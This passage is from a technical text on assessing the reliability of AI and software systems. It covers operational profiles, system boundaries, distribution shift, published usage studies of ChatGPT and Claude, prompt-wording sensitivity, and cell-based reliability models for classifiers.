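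Pietrantuono and colleagues mention two further studies that disagree in the same way, and attribute the disagreement to differences in the assessment models and the cases. They also note a common limitation of this work, that the researchers knew the true reliability or assumed that they did. The operator of a real service would discover the effect of a wrong profile only after long use. At Bell Labs, for instance, only a beta test revealed the gap that *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* attributed to the profile.

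HIP-LLM reports a similar exercise on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.586, using the correct profile, a version with errors of up to 20 per cent in each share, and one copied from the sizes of the datasets. With 1,900 tests and the simplest of the statistical models, the estimates were off by 0.008, 0.012 and 0.013 respectively. With ten times as many tests, the errors were 0.007, 0.003 and 0.005, so the correct profile gave the largest error. Differences this small are hard to separate from chance. They are also about the size expected from the bound, because an error of 20 per cent in every share can put only about a tenth of use in the wrong class. The result is reassuring for a profile that is roughly right and complete, but not for one that is missing a class.

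Another option is to treat the profile as uncertain. Pietrantuono and colleagues represent each partition's share of requests with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for uncertain proportions that add up to one, and update it as requests arrive. In their five-partition example, the first 4,000 requests give an expected failure probability of 0.0025. If the next 100 requests follow the earlier mix and none fails, the estimate falls slightly, to 0.0024. If instead 45 of the 100 land in the second partition and four of the 100 fail, it rises to 0.0034. Nearly all of the rise comes from the four failures, because 100 requests barely change shares estimated from 4,000. The method therefore estimates a stable profile well but adjusts slowly to a sudden change in use, unless the analyst gives less weight to old requests.

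## Where the system ends and its environment begins

The letter assistant's failure rate can change even if the mix of letters stays the same. The developer may install a new character-recognition program or rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every request. Other customers' use of the server may slow it down. To judge whether an earlier test result still holds, an assessor has to decide which of these changes altered the system and which altered its environment. Software has no physical casing to mark its boundary, as a chip does, so the assessor has to define one.

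### Whether training data can be environment

Hong and colleagues count the training dataset as part of the environment, alongside physical conditions such as vibration. The pairing is odd because vibration affects a chip while it runs, whereas training is finished before anyone uses the model. After that, the dataset affects the model's outputs only through the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Deleting the dataset after release would not change those outputs.

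The dataset gives a rough idea of where the developer has grounds to expect the model to work, much as a bridge's design load, a figure in the engineer's documents, describes the lorries the engineer had in mind. The bridge's environment is the lorries that actually cross it. Hong and colleagues come close to this distinction when they explain distribution shift as a difference between the operating environment and the training-set environment, which treats the two as separate. They also sort the factors that affect AI reliability into operating environment, data and model, which puts data outside the environment.

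The operational profile should come from the system's expected use rather than its training dataset. If the dataset marked the boundary, a developer could excuse any failure on an object missing from it. For example, a self-driving car's crash into an overturned lorry wouldn't count as a failure under the stated conditions if the training data contained no overturned lorries, however often passengers met them on the road. The boundary would also be inaccurate, because models often recognise objects missing from the training data and sometimes fail on objects included in it. The dataset can still help an assessor guess where in the expected use failures will cluster.

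Data that the system reads while it runs is part of its environment. This includes documents that a model looks up to answer a question, just as it includes the other input the model receives. The boundary can also move during use. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) note in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that machine-learning systems can in theory go on learning in operation, in which case the input they receive becomes part of the later model.

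### Inputs that no user sends

A profile based only on what users request leaves out much of what reaches a program. A word processor may request memory from the operating system and not get it, open a file that another program has damaged, or wait for a printer that never responds. Two offices whose staff type the same things can see different failure rates because one has a full disk.

Whittaker and Voas (2000), in *Toward a more reliable theory of software reliability*, called the field's notions of time and operational profile incomplete. They wanted to redefine reliability as a function of the application's complexity, the effectiveness of its tests and its operating environment, but admitted that nobody yet had an equation that combined all three. The operating environment clearly belongs in the definition. Complexity and test effectiveness are harder to accept, because they are evidence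 about how reliable a program is likely to be. Careless testing doesn't make unchanged code fail more often, though it does leave the assessor knowing less about its reliability.

Four years later, in *An extended operational profile model*, Gittens, Lutfiyya and Bauer argued that a list of operations and their probabilities is too limited for most industrial applications, and proposed a formal extension. Two hypothetical banks that search their customer records equally often would have the same list, even if one held ten thousand records and the other forty million, and only the larger bank's searches ran out of memory.

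### Drawing the boundary before the profile

Luqi, Berzins and Dailey (2009), in *Driving Automated Open-Architecture Testing*, studied modular software for US Navy weapon systems, where engineers reuse the same module in many combinations. In their method, the profile designer first defines the module's boundary and its interfaces with its surroundings, then estimates what will cross those interfaces and how often. They also hold that engineers must retest proven software when its environment changes, which the Ariane project failed to do. The Navy's procedure called for an integration test after every change to the software or configuration, but these tests were so costly that they often took place only every one or two years.

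For the letter assistant, the boundary determines what counts as a demand and which errors occur inside the system. If the system is the whole assistant, a demand is a scanned letter, and a word misread by the character-recognition program is an error inside the system. If the system is only the language model, the character-recognition program is part of the environment. A demand is then the text that program produces, including any misreadings, so the operational profile has to cover how often the program misreads a digit in a date.

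Both boundaries are legitimate. A clinic that buys the assistant needs a reliability figure for the whole assistant, while the language model's developer can answer only for the model. It would be a mistake to test the model on clean text and publish the result as the reliability of an assistant that reads scans. Zhao argues more generally that accurate responses alone cannot establish the reliability of a workflow that includes retrieval, tools or human review. Such workflows often involve several companies. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a chain of responsibility that includes data producers and cloud providers, and they give character recognition as an example of a service that a cloud provider supplies.

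### Two current ways to draw the line

Zhao separates the thing under test from the way people use it. The assessed version is the exact combination of model, dependencies and settings to which a reliability claim applies. For a language-model service, Zhao includes in it:

- the weights and the system prompt;
- decoding, the rule by which the service picks each next word;
- retrieval, the step that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt;
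- filters;
- caching, which stores earlier results for reuse;
- routing, which decides where each request goes.

The profile then describes the users and what they ask. Another list covers the scoring rubric and the judge, because a stricter judge raises the measured failure rate even when the service has not changed.

This separation makes it easy to see which part of an assessment a change affects. If the users change, the analyst can often reweight the old results, but if the system prompt changes, those results apply to a different version and reweighting cannot correct for that. The weakness of the separation is that an item recorded as fixed can still vary. For example, an operator can record the caching rule, but the contents of the cache change by the minute. Zhao's own lists overlap here, since the assessed version includes retrieval and the profile includes "retrieval and serving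 conditions".

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count more things as part of the environment. (Yili Hong is also the first author of the 2021 paper that treats training data as environment.) They tie a reliability claim to a failure definition, a body of evidence and an operational envelope. The envelope specifies the intended users, input distributions, assumptions about the toolchain, expected drift in context, and adversarial conditions. The evidence holds only while these stay "materially unchanged".

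An envelope keeps every assumption in one document, including those whose frequency nobody knows. This suits software agents, which call other programs and act on the results. But it mixes input distributions, which have probabilities, with toolchain assumptions, such as "the calendar service replies within five seconds", which are either true or false. This can hide the fact that nobody has estimated how often the calendar service is slow. The developer can also dismiss any failure during a slow spell as outside the envelope, an excuse similar to the one about training data. Pan and colleagues also don't specify how large a change must be to count as material.

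People are hard to place in either scheme. Pan and colleagues count human oversight as part of the system and intended users as part of the envelope. They describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action, although no component seems to have failed on its own. The technician is both the user and the human check on the answer. An assessor who treats the technician only as a user would leave out the chance that the technician notices the error. Treating the technician only as a check would mean assuming how often technicians ask such questions.

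The two approaches differ less in practice than in terminology. Pan and colleagues also want results for the exact configuration in service, and they want every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow recorded and the affected parts retested.

### Failure as a function of three things

An assessor can avoid much of the argument over labels by writing down everything that affects the outcome. Let x be the demand, s the internal state, meaning whatever the system has kept from earlier work, and c the surrounding conditions. Let F(x, s, c) be 1 if the assessed version fails on that combination and 0 if it succeeds. The probability of failure on demand is then

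p = Σ P(x, s, c) × F(x, s, c),

where the sum runs over all combinations and P(x, s, c) is the share of use in which each one occurs. For a model that picks its words partly at random, F is a probability between 0 and 1. If the tester holds the conditions constant and resets the state before every demand, only x varies. The sum then reduces to the simple formula that Zhao gives for a deterministic program.

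P has to describe the three together. Suppose the assistant fails only when a scanned letter reaches a busy server. Scans are 40 per cent of the letters, and the server is busy for 25 per cent of requests. If the two are unrelated, 10 per cent of requests fail. If all the scans arrive at quiet times, none fail, and if every request at busy times is a scan, 25 per cent fail. An operator who logs scans and server load separately cannot tell these cases apart. Luqi and colleagues suggest conditional statistics for such dependencies, which here would mean recording the share of scans at busy times and at quiet times.

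### Fix it, sample it or bound it

An assessor can do three things with any condition that might affect failure.

The operator can fix a condition at one value and record it, and the reliability claim then covers only that value. This simplifies testing but quickly narrows the claim. Ten settings with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations, and testing one gives no direct evidence about the other 1,023. The operator must also actually control the condition.

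Testers can sample an operating condition by varying it from test to test in the proportions expected in use. This need not take more tests, since 2,995 successes under randomly drawn conditions still support the claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, now averaged over the conditions. But the average is weak evidence about a rare condition. One that occurs in 1 per cent of use will appear in about 30 of the tests, and 30 successes rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 per cent, which is all the assurance they give a customer who always works under that condition.

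The assessor can try to **bound the harm** the condition could do. If it arises in at most 2 per cent of demands, it can add at most 2 percentage points to the failure probability, as with the untested handwritten letters. If there is a good argument for which value is worst, the tester can run every test at that value. Luqi and colleagues report that testers often want a worst-case profile as well as a normal one. Similarly, when the frequencies are uncertain, Zhao suggests working with a justified set of candidate distributions and reporting the least favourable result.

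When a condition can change from one demand to the next, the worst-case failure probability can be higher than it would be under any fixed condition. Suppose two versions of a library each make the assistant fail on 1 per cent of letters, but on different letters. A service that uses only one version has a failure probability of 1 per cent. If its servers run a mixture of the two, the probability could be as high as 2 per cent, because each letter that one version mishandles might happen to reach that version.

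Comparing outputs gives another kind of bound. If two library versions give different outputs on at most a fraction δ of demands, their failure probabilities differ by at most δ, because the oracle gives the same verdict when both outputs for a demand are identical. The tester can run the same 2,995 demands through both versions without judging whether any answer is correct. If all the outputs match, δ is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the service's failure probability under the old library is already known to be below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, then under the new library it is below 0.2 per cent with at least 90 per cent confidence. The comparison works only if the model chooses its words without randomness. The bound is also pessimistic, because many differences in wording are harmless.

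*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how to take a worst-case reliability bound obtained for a conventional program under one profile and rescale it by how much more or less often each segment of the code runs under another. In some cases this gives a maximum failure rate for any change of profile. The method would be hard to carry over to a neural network, which runs much the same code for every input, so the segment counts would barely change between a question the model answers well and one it gets wrong.

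Whether to fix, sample or bound a condition depends mainly on how much operators control and know about it. If they control the condition, they can fix it. If they can't control it but can measure how often each value occurs, they can sample it. Otherwise they need a bound, though some conditions have no useful bound.

### Six hard cases

| Condition | Treatment | In practice | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
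| System prompt | Fix | Record the full text | Forgetting that the prompt inserts the date or the customer's name, which vary and need sampling |
| Retrieval index | Fix a snapshot, or sample | Keep a dated copy, or test on copies from many dates | Recording the search program but not the documents |
| Conversation memory | Sample, with a fixed reset rule | Test with histories of realistic length and content | Starting every test with an empty memory |
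| Library version | Fix, then bound at each update | Record the version and compare outputs before and after | Letting automatic updates install a new version |
| Batch size on a shared server | Sample, or bound | Spread the tests over busy and quiet hours | Running all the tests at night |
| Provider's silent model update | Fix, if the provider allows it | Agree on a dated version that the provider will not alter | Treating a product name as a version |

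The word "retrieval" covers several things. The search program and its settings belong to the assessed version. The documents in the index are a condition, which changes as staff add and remove them. Zhao also allows for the search to return different but equally valid passages for the same request, which is variation within one demand. The superseded procedure in the maintenance example is a problem of timing. If engineers replace a procedure on Monday but the index isn't updated until Friday, technicians get the old version for four days, even though the search program works as before. A test on a snapshot in which the index matches the current procedures would not reveal this, so the tester has to sample the delay as well.

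Memory complicates the boundary because the system helps create it. The state s on the tenth request depends on the first nine, so the tester can't sample it separately from the demands. Pan and colleagues extend the point to long-running agents, whose later behaviour depends on task lists, permissions, credentials and the effects they have already had on the outside world. An agent that enters a wrong date in a shared calendar may read it back a week later as a fact. The agent's output is then part of its environment, and resetting the agent doesn't correct the calendar. Pan and colleagues propose recording each item of state with its provenance and whether it can be recovered.

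Some systems learn from experience by making lasting changes to their own parameters. Pan and colleagues treat each retained update as a repair that creates a new version, which then has to qualify again. This gives a workable rule that counts notes in memory as state and changed weights as a new version. The rule is partly a convention, because ten thousand notes might alter an assistant's behaviour more than a small adjustment to its weights.

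The batch size is the number of requests that a server processes together, and it can affect the rounding in a model's arithmetic. A customer of a shared service cannot set or see it, but tests spread over a typical week will still sample batch sizes in roughly the right proportions.

None of the three treatments works after a silent update if the provider offers no fixed version. The customer doesn't control the model, and past traffic gives no frequencies for a model that didn't exist at the time. Without evidence about the new model, the only certain upper bound on its failure probability is 1. The old claim applies only until the update, and the customer may not know when that happened.

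### The same weights at two companies

Suppose two companies download the same open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and each sells access to it. The first company adds a long system prompt and cuts off any reply that takes more than 60 seconds. The second does neither. A customer of the first company can lose the end of a reply to the time limit, a failure that the second company's customers will not have. For a reliability claim, the companies are therefore running two assessed versions, although a definition based on weights alone would count one system. A good test record at one company does not transfer to the other.

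Suppose both companies have the same prompt, time limit, libraries and chips, and only their traffic differs. If the assessor samples server load, both companies use the same assessed version under different profiles, and results from the busy company can be reweighted for the quiet one as long as some of the tests ran in quiet hours. If the assessor fixed the load at the busy company's level, the claim doesn't cover the quiet company. The number of systems and the evidence a buyer can reuse therefore depend on what the claim holds fixed, but the failure probabilities don't.

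A difference between two servers matters only if F can depend on it. No two servers are identical in every respect, but this does not make each one a separate system. The colour of a server's casing can be ignored because it could not plausibly alter an answer. For less obvious differences, such as a new driver, the output comparison can show how much they matter.

Two services built on the same model may count as two versions, but their failures may not be independent. If the model has learnt a false statement about tax law, both services will probably repeat it. Suppose each service fails on 1 per cent of questions. If the failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.01 per cent, and a customer who asks both and trusts them when they agree might expect that rate. If the failures come entirely from the shared weights, both fail on the same 1 per cent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments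 in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they warn against simply multiplying the reliabilities of such components.

### Permitted conditions and likely conditions

Engineers of self-driving cars use another description of the environment, the operational design domain. It lists the conditions in which the automated system is meant to work, such as city streets below 50 kilometres an hour, by day or night, in dry weather or rain. It contains no probabilities, but Zhao points out that assessing such a car's reliability requires probabilities within the domain as well as a list of possible scenarios.

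For example, two taxi companies run the same car, and both comply fully with the same domain. The car fails on 1 trip in 10,000 in dry weather and on 10 in 10,000 in rain. One company works in a city where 5 per cent of trips are in rain, and its cars fail on 1.45 trips in 10,000. The other works in a city where 40 per cent of trips are in rain, and its cars fail on 4.6 trips in 10,000, about three times as many.

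A domain is still useful on its own where a condition has a hard limit. The reused inertial unit on Ariane 5 needed a stated maximum for the value that overflowed, and a probability would not have been more useful. Pan and colleagues' operational envelope combines a profile, in its input distributions, with toolchain assumptions that work like a domain.

Demands from outside the domain can still reach the system unless something enforces the boundary. Suppose the letter assistant's domain excludes handwriting, but 2 per cent of the post is handwritten. A check detects 95 per cent of the handwritten letters and passes them to a clerk. The other 5 per cent, or 0.1 per cent of all letters, reach the assistant, which in the worst case fails on every one. If its failure rate on the rest of the post is at most 0.1 per cent, the failure rate for the whole service is at most about 0.2 per cent, compared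 with 2.1 per cent without the check. This counts a letter passed to the clerk as a success. A clinic that bought the assistant to spare its clerks may disagree, so it should settle in its requirements how to count these letters before testing begins.

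## Data as environment

The letters that the assistant receives at a clinic seldom have the same mix as the letters its developers worked with. The training distribution, the mixture of examples from which a model learnt, can differ from both the test profile and the operational profile, often for good reason. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that training data usually gives every category similar weight, because developers want the model to do well on all of them and may not yet know how people will use it. A test set split from the same collection has the same balance, so its score measures performance on a mixture that may never occur in use.

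### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The joint distribution of an input x and its correct answer y factors as either P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y), and the common shifts are named after the factor that changes. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer.

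A classifier that marks a clinic's letters as urgent or routine could face three kinds of shift in its data. Covariate shift occurs if more letters arrive as scans but the same contents are still urgent. Label shift occurs if an epidemic brings more urgent letters of the usual kinds. Concept shift occurs if the clinic decides that complaints now count as urgent.

Label shift alone can change the error rate of a fixed classifier. Suppose a classifier misses 20 per cent of urgent letters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of routine ones. On a balanced test set it is wrong on 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 11 per cent of letters. In an ordinary month, when 5 per cent of letters are urgent, the error rate is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 2.9 per cent. In an epidemic that raises the urgent share to 30 per cent, it is 7.4 per cent. Staff who judge the classifier by its flags would nevertheless think it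 had improved, because the share of flagged letters that are really routine falls from 32 per cent in the ordinary month to 5.5 per cent in the epidemic.

The operator can estimate the new class mix without labelling any letters. If a share u of letters is urgent, the classifier flags 0.80u + 0.02(1 − u) of all letters. In a week when it flags 20 per cent, u is (0.20 − 0.02)/0.78, or about 23 per cent, and the error rate is about 6.2 per cent.

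That calculation is valid only for pure label shift. When the clinic changes its rule on complaints, the letters and the flags look the same as the week before, but every unflagged complaint is now a failure. Reweighting old results doesn't help, because the failure rates of the classes have changed, not only their shares. Somebody has to label new letters under the new rule. Real shifts are often mixtures. An epidemic may bring both more urgent letters and symptoms that no earlier letter mentioned.

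### A year of change in ChatGPT's traffic

OpenAI has published measurements of how its consumer ChatGPT traffic changed. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. A language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, which the researchers merged into seven topics.

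| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (tailored advice, tutoring) | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else, by subtraction | 7% | 11% |

About 19 per cent of use moved from one topic to another. This share is the total variation distance d, so the bound on profile changes applies. If failure rates in the best and worst topics differed by ten percentage points, this shift could change the overall failure probability by up to 1.9 points. A finer list of topics might show more movement, since a switch from editing emails to writing fiction stays within "writing".

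The share of work-related messages fell from 47 to 27 per cent between June 2024 and June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to existing users changing what they asked for, and less to differences between new and existing users. A company with a stable list of customers therefore can't assume that its operational profile is stable.

The study tracks these changes in what people ask but doesn't directly measure how often the answers fail. Its nearest substitute is a classifier that looks for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. By that measure, good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by 1.7 to one for multimedia, 2.7 to one for technical help and more than seven to one for self-expression. The overall ratio rose from about three in late 2024 to more than four by July 2025. OpenAI also released new models during that time, so the ratio can't separate the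 effect of a better service from that of an easier mix of requests.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same main title, covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found that expressive conversations, in which people share views or feelings, had grown to roughly a fifth of all conversations in each country. The share also grew within individual users. In OpenAI's worldwide sample, 13.8 per cent of messages were expressive in late June 2025, although shares of messages and conversations are not strictly comparable. This growth makes reliability harder to assess, because when a user asks for neither information nor a task, the oracle has little to check the reply against.

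### From usage records to a profile

The OpenAI researchers began with a list of categories and counted the messages in each. Anthropic's system Clio instead derives the categories from the conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how a language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries into clusters. A model then writes a title for each cluster and arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy.

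The researchers ran Clio on one million conversations from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai. Web and mobile application development was the largest category, with over 10 per cent of conversations. Writing, research and education each accounted for 6 to 10 per cent. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an operator could afford one every month.

A fixed list of operations is better for comparing one month with the next, while clustering can reveal operations that nobody thought to list. An operator can use both by clustering a first sample to find the operations, then counting later traffic against the resulting fixed list. Clio also records attributes such as language and number of turns for each conversation, so an analyst can see which tasks occur under which conditions. Separate totals for tasks and languages would not show this.

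The analyst has to decide whether to count conversations or messages. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message per conversation, and the weights they describe adjust for total daily volume but not for conversation length. If half of all conversations were single questions and half were ten-message editing sessions, this sample would show an even split, but editing would account for 91 per cent of messages. The sample would suit a claim about conversations but would mislead an assessor who counts each reply as one demand on the system.

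A message may also mean little without the messages before it. In an example from the study, a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then types "10 more". The classifier therefore also reads up to ten earlier messages.

Chance error is tiny in samples of this size. A 4 per cent share estimated from 1.1 million messages has a standard error of about 0.02 of a percentage point. Classification errors are larger. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category. Random guessing would have got 5 per cent right, which suggests there were about twenty categories. If the 6 per cent of errors scatter evenly over the other categories, a task that makes up 1 per cent of real use appears to make up about 1.3 per cent. A task that makes up 0.1 per cent appears to make up 0.4 per cent, and most of the conversations filed under it belong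 elsewhere. Analysts can correct for this if people have checked enough of the labels, but for a rare task they need to check a great many.

### What the records leave out

Published usage data also omit rare tasks for privacy reasons. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding rare patterns. Anthropic removes those thresholds when it uses Clio for safety investigations, so a provider's own staff can see parts of the profile that outsiders can't. The OpenAI study also hides work activities with fewer than 100 users. If the hidden tasks make up 2 per cent of use, they limit a reliability claim just as the untested handwritten letters did.

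OpenAI's sample also omits deleted conversations and users who opted out of sharing their messages for training, gave their age as under 18, or had not logged in. Both studies leave out business plans and traffic through the API, the interface that lets other programs call the model. The letter assistant would probably reach its model through an API, so neither study covers traffic like its own.

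Exclusions from a dataset can also look like a change in demand. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that requests for technical help may have declined because programmers moved to the API and to coding agents. If so, the demand moved to tools that the records exclude.

Users give feedback selectively, as Zhao notes, and OpenAI's satisfaction measure works only when the user writes again. If a service fails on 10 per cent of requests, and users complain after 40 per cent of failures but express thanks after only 10 per cent of successes, bad signals make up 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or 31 per cent of all signals, about three times the true failure rate. If people who ask for pictures complain more readily than people who ask for advice, the two topics will have different ratios even when they fail equally often. The ratios are more useful for following one topic over time, as long as users' complaining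 habits stay the same.

An operational profile based on one provider's users can be a poor match for another's. Programming accounts for 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages, while Chatterji and colleagues cite 33 per cent for conversations with Claude. The Claude figure covers only work-related conversations, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. Among work-related ChatGPT messages, technical help, which includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, made up just over 10 per cent in July 2025. The gap is then about threefold instead of eightfold, which is still large enough to matter to an assessor who applies one provider's profile to another.

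Public collections of conversations have the same problem. Tamkin and colleagues found that one, WildChat, contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, and that another, LMSYS-1M-Chat, contained more conversations in which people deliberately tested the model's limits. Conversations also differ by country and language. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the four-country study, warns that evaluators who test mainly in English, and who treat emotional support and task completion as separate domains, will miss the typical conversation in those countries.

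Published usage studies are therefore most useful as a first draft of a profile, or as a check for obvious gaps in an operator's list of uses. The share of each use should come from the operator's own traffic. Before launch, the operator has to rely on a pilot or a comparable service and allow for more uncertainty.

### Two wordings of one request

Even a perfect count of task types would leave out how people phrase their requests. Suppose the assistant fails on 2 per cent of summaries when receptionists ask in a full sentence and 30 per cent when they type a fragment. Summaries would then fail 4.8 per cent of the time at a clinic where a tenth of requests are fragments, and 16 per cent of the time at a clinic where half are. The two clinics could have identical profiles over task types, and a tester who writes only full sentences would report 2 per cent for both.

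In the best-known measurement of this effect, which Zhao reports, Sclar and colleagues varied the format of prompts without changing their meaning. They tested LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on prompts containing a few worked examples. Its accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The choice of format could also change how models compared with one another.

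This result is now mainly of historical interest. Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and found that those adapted to follow instructions were more stable across prompts. The adapted models also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. A 2026 assistant would probably show a spread smaller than 76 points, but the comparison covered earlier model families, so an operator needs to test the version being assessed.

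The 76 points are also the gap between the best and worst formats. As Zhao points out, this gap shows that format can matter, but not how often it causes failures in use. If one request in a thousand arrived in the worst format and the rest in the best, the worst format would add less than 0.08 percentage points to the failure probability. Some of a measured gap may also come from the oracle. Some prompt formats make full-sentence answers more likely, and an automatic check that accepts only the single letter "B" will reject a correct answer that spells out the option.

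To measure the variation in a current service, testers need several wordings of each demand. Zhao suggests taking them from users' edits, naturally occurring alternatives, and exercises where people phrase a given request in their own words. Machine-made paraphrases are easier to produce, but someone has to check that the correct answer hasn't changed and that real users would write that way.

For a fixed number of tests, repeating demands in several wordings makes the estimate of the overall failure probability less precise. An assessor who has 1,000 tests and wants only that estimate should use 1,000 different demands with one randomly drawn wording each. If the assessor instead uses 100 demands with ten wordings each, and results for the same demand have a correlation of 0.6, the tests give about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or 156, independent ones. But repetition identifies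 requests that succeed in one wording and fail in another, which a developer can try to fix. A sensible compromise is to test most demands once and a random subset in several wordings.

### Adding up small cells

Image classifiers have the same weakness. A classifier can give different labels to two pictures that look identical to a person, so a correct label on one picture is limited evidence that the classifier will label similar pictures correctly. Zhao and colleagues built a reliability model that divides the possible inputs into small cells of near neighbours. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs fall there in use and how often the classifier errs there, then multiply the two estimates. The sum of these products is the same weighted average as before, with thousands of tiny classes.

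Their main example, a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, has inputs with only two coordinates. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method's four steps at greater length.

1. Choose the size of the cells. The closest pair of points with different labels is 0.004013 apart, so the researchers use cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells. They assume that all points in so small a cell have the same correct label.
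2. Estimate each cell's probability of use. The researchers place a small hill over every data point and add the hills together, a technique known as kernel density estimation. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its share of use.
3. Estimate each cell's misclassification rate. The researchers draw random points from the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. A cell that contains data takes its correct label from the data. If data points in the same cell disagree, the method assumes a failure rate of 1. For an empty cell, the classifier's own majority vote supplies the label.
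4. Multiply and add.

For one trained classifier, the sum weighted by use was 0.49 per cent, while a plain average over the cells gave 0.30 per cent. The weighted figure was higher because the classifier made most of its errors near the border between the classes, which ran through the busiest part of the square.

The second step needs no labels, so an operator can fit the profile to raw usage records and save the expensive labelled data for the third step.

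The result is open to doubt, however, because the same classifier's error rate on an ordinary test set was 1.8 per cent, almost four times the weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's robustness. But their method assumes that the dataset is a random sample from the operational profile, and if the test set is such a sample too, the classifier's error rate on it directly estimates the same probability as the weighted sum. The treatment of empty cells may explain part of the gap. The method uses the classifier's own votes to define the correct answer in an empty cell, so it finds no failure where the classifier is consistently wrong. The researchers concede that relying on these votes is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

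Their confidence bound is also too optimistic. It treats the estimates for all cells as independent, although neighbouring cells owe their shares of use to the same data points. (The arithmetic looks wrong as well. The paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899 per cent, but its own formula would put the bound near 0.88 per cent. The printed bound follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.)

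The method fails in high dimensions because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels. Splitting each pixel's brightness range in half would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Nearly all would be empty, and Dong and colleagues note that only a small share of the cells correspond to physically plausible images.

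For images, the researchers therefore compromised by training a neural network to compress each picture into a few numbers, eight for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. They divided this compressed space into cells and tested only the most heavily used ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the reported speeds, this takes about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR10. The estimated misclassification rate exceeded the test error on both datasets, at 3.7 per cent against 2.4 per cent for MNIST and 23.4 per cent against 8.5 per cent for CIFAR10.

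The higher figures come from testing slightly altered versions of the images as well as the originals. They are better estimates of reliability only if cameras produce such alterations. The two-dimensional model assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, but real variation in lighting or focus has its own distribution. A classifier that fails on random pixel noise may still correctly classify images taken at dusk.

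Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, for example, 99 per cent of use. The assessor can then assume that the untested cells always fail, as with the untested handwritten letters, and this adds a percentage point to the bound. Alternatively, they suggest giving them the average failure rate of the tested cells, which assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

Text poses a further difficulty because the model relies on nearby inputs having the same correct answer, and "pay this invoice" and "do not pay this invoice" are close by most measures of distance. Zhao later warned that closeness in a model's internal representation does not show that two requests mean the same thing. For language models, the part of the method most likely to remain useful is recording a share of use and a failure rate for each group of equivalent requests, though people still have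 to decide which requests are equivalent.

### Failures that users are likely to meet

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it is very close to one the model classifies correctly. It may arise without an adversary, for instance from dust on a lens. Most methods of searching for such inputs ignore how often they occur in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that this wastes much of a testing budget. They propose looking for operational adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to occur in future operation. They leave out inputs that attackers choose, because a probability distribution is a poor model of an attacker's behaviour.

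A realistic example is operational only if the software would encounter it in use. A photograph of a stop sign half covered in snow is realistic, but a car in Singapore will not encounter such a sign. Frequency also matters. A road-sign camera might have two weaknesses, low sun and snow. Low sun affects one image in 200 and causes errors in 10 per cent of them. Snow affects one image in 100,000 and causes errors in 90 per cent of them. The error rate is higher in snow, but fixing the low-sun weakness would remove about 55 times as many errors as fixing the snow weakness.

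In the proposed method, testers learn the operational profile, then select starting images that are common in use and likely to be near a failure. They alter each image in plausible ways, using the model's gradients to find the changes most likely to cause an error. Developers retrain the model on the failures found, reassess its reliability, and repeat the process until the model reaches the required level. They must reassess reliability because the search is a form of debug testing, and because retraining can alter the model's answers to other inputs.

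The 2021 paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. It also sets no threshold for "relatively high", so two teams could disagree about whether a given failure is operational. A ranking by frequency, like Adams's figure for IBM's faults, does not account for how much harm each failure does.

### Data the system fetches for itself

A system often receives data that no user sent. A chatbot may search a collection of documents before it answers, and a fraud detector may load a file of current warning signs every few minutes. A bad shared file can spoil every answer until someone replaces it, whereas a badly worded request usually spoils only one.

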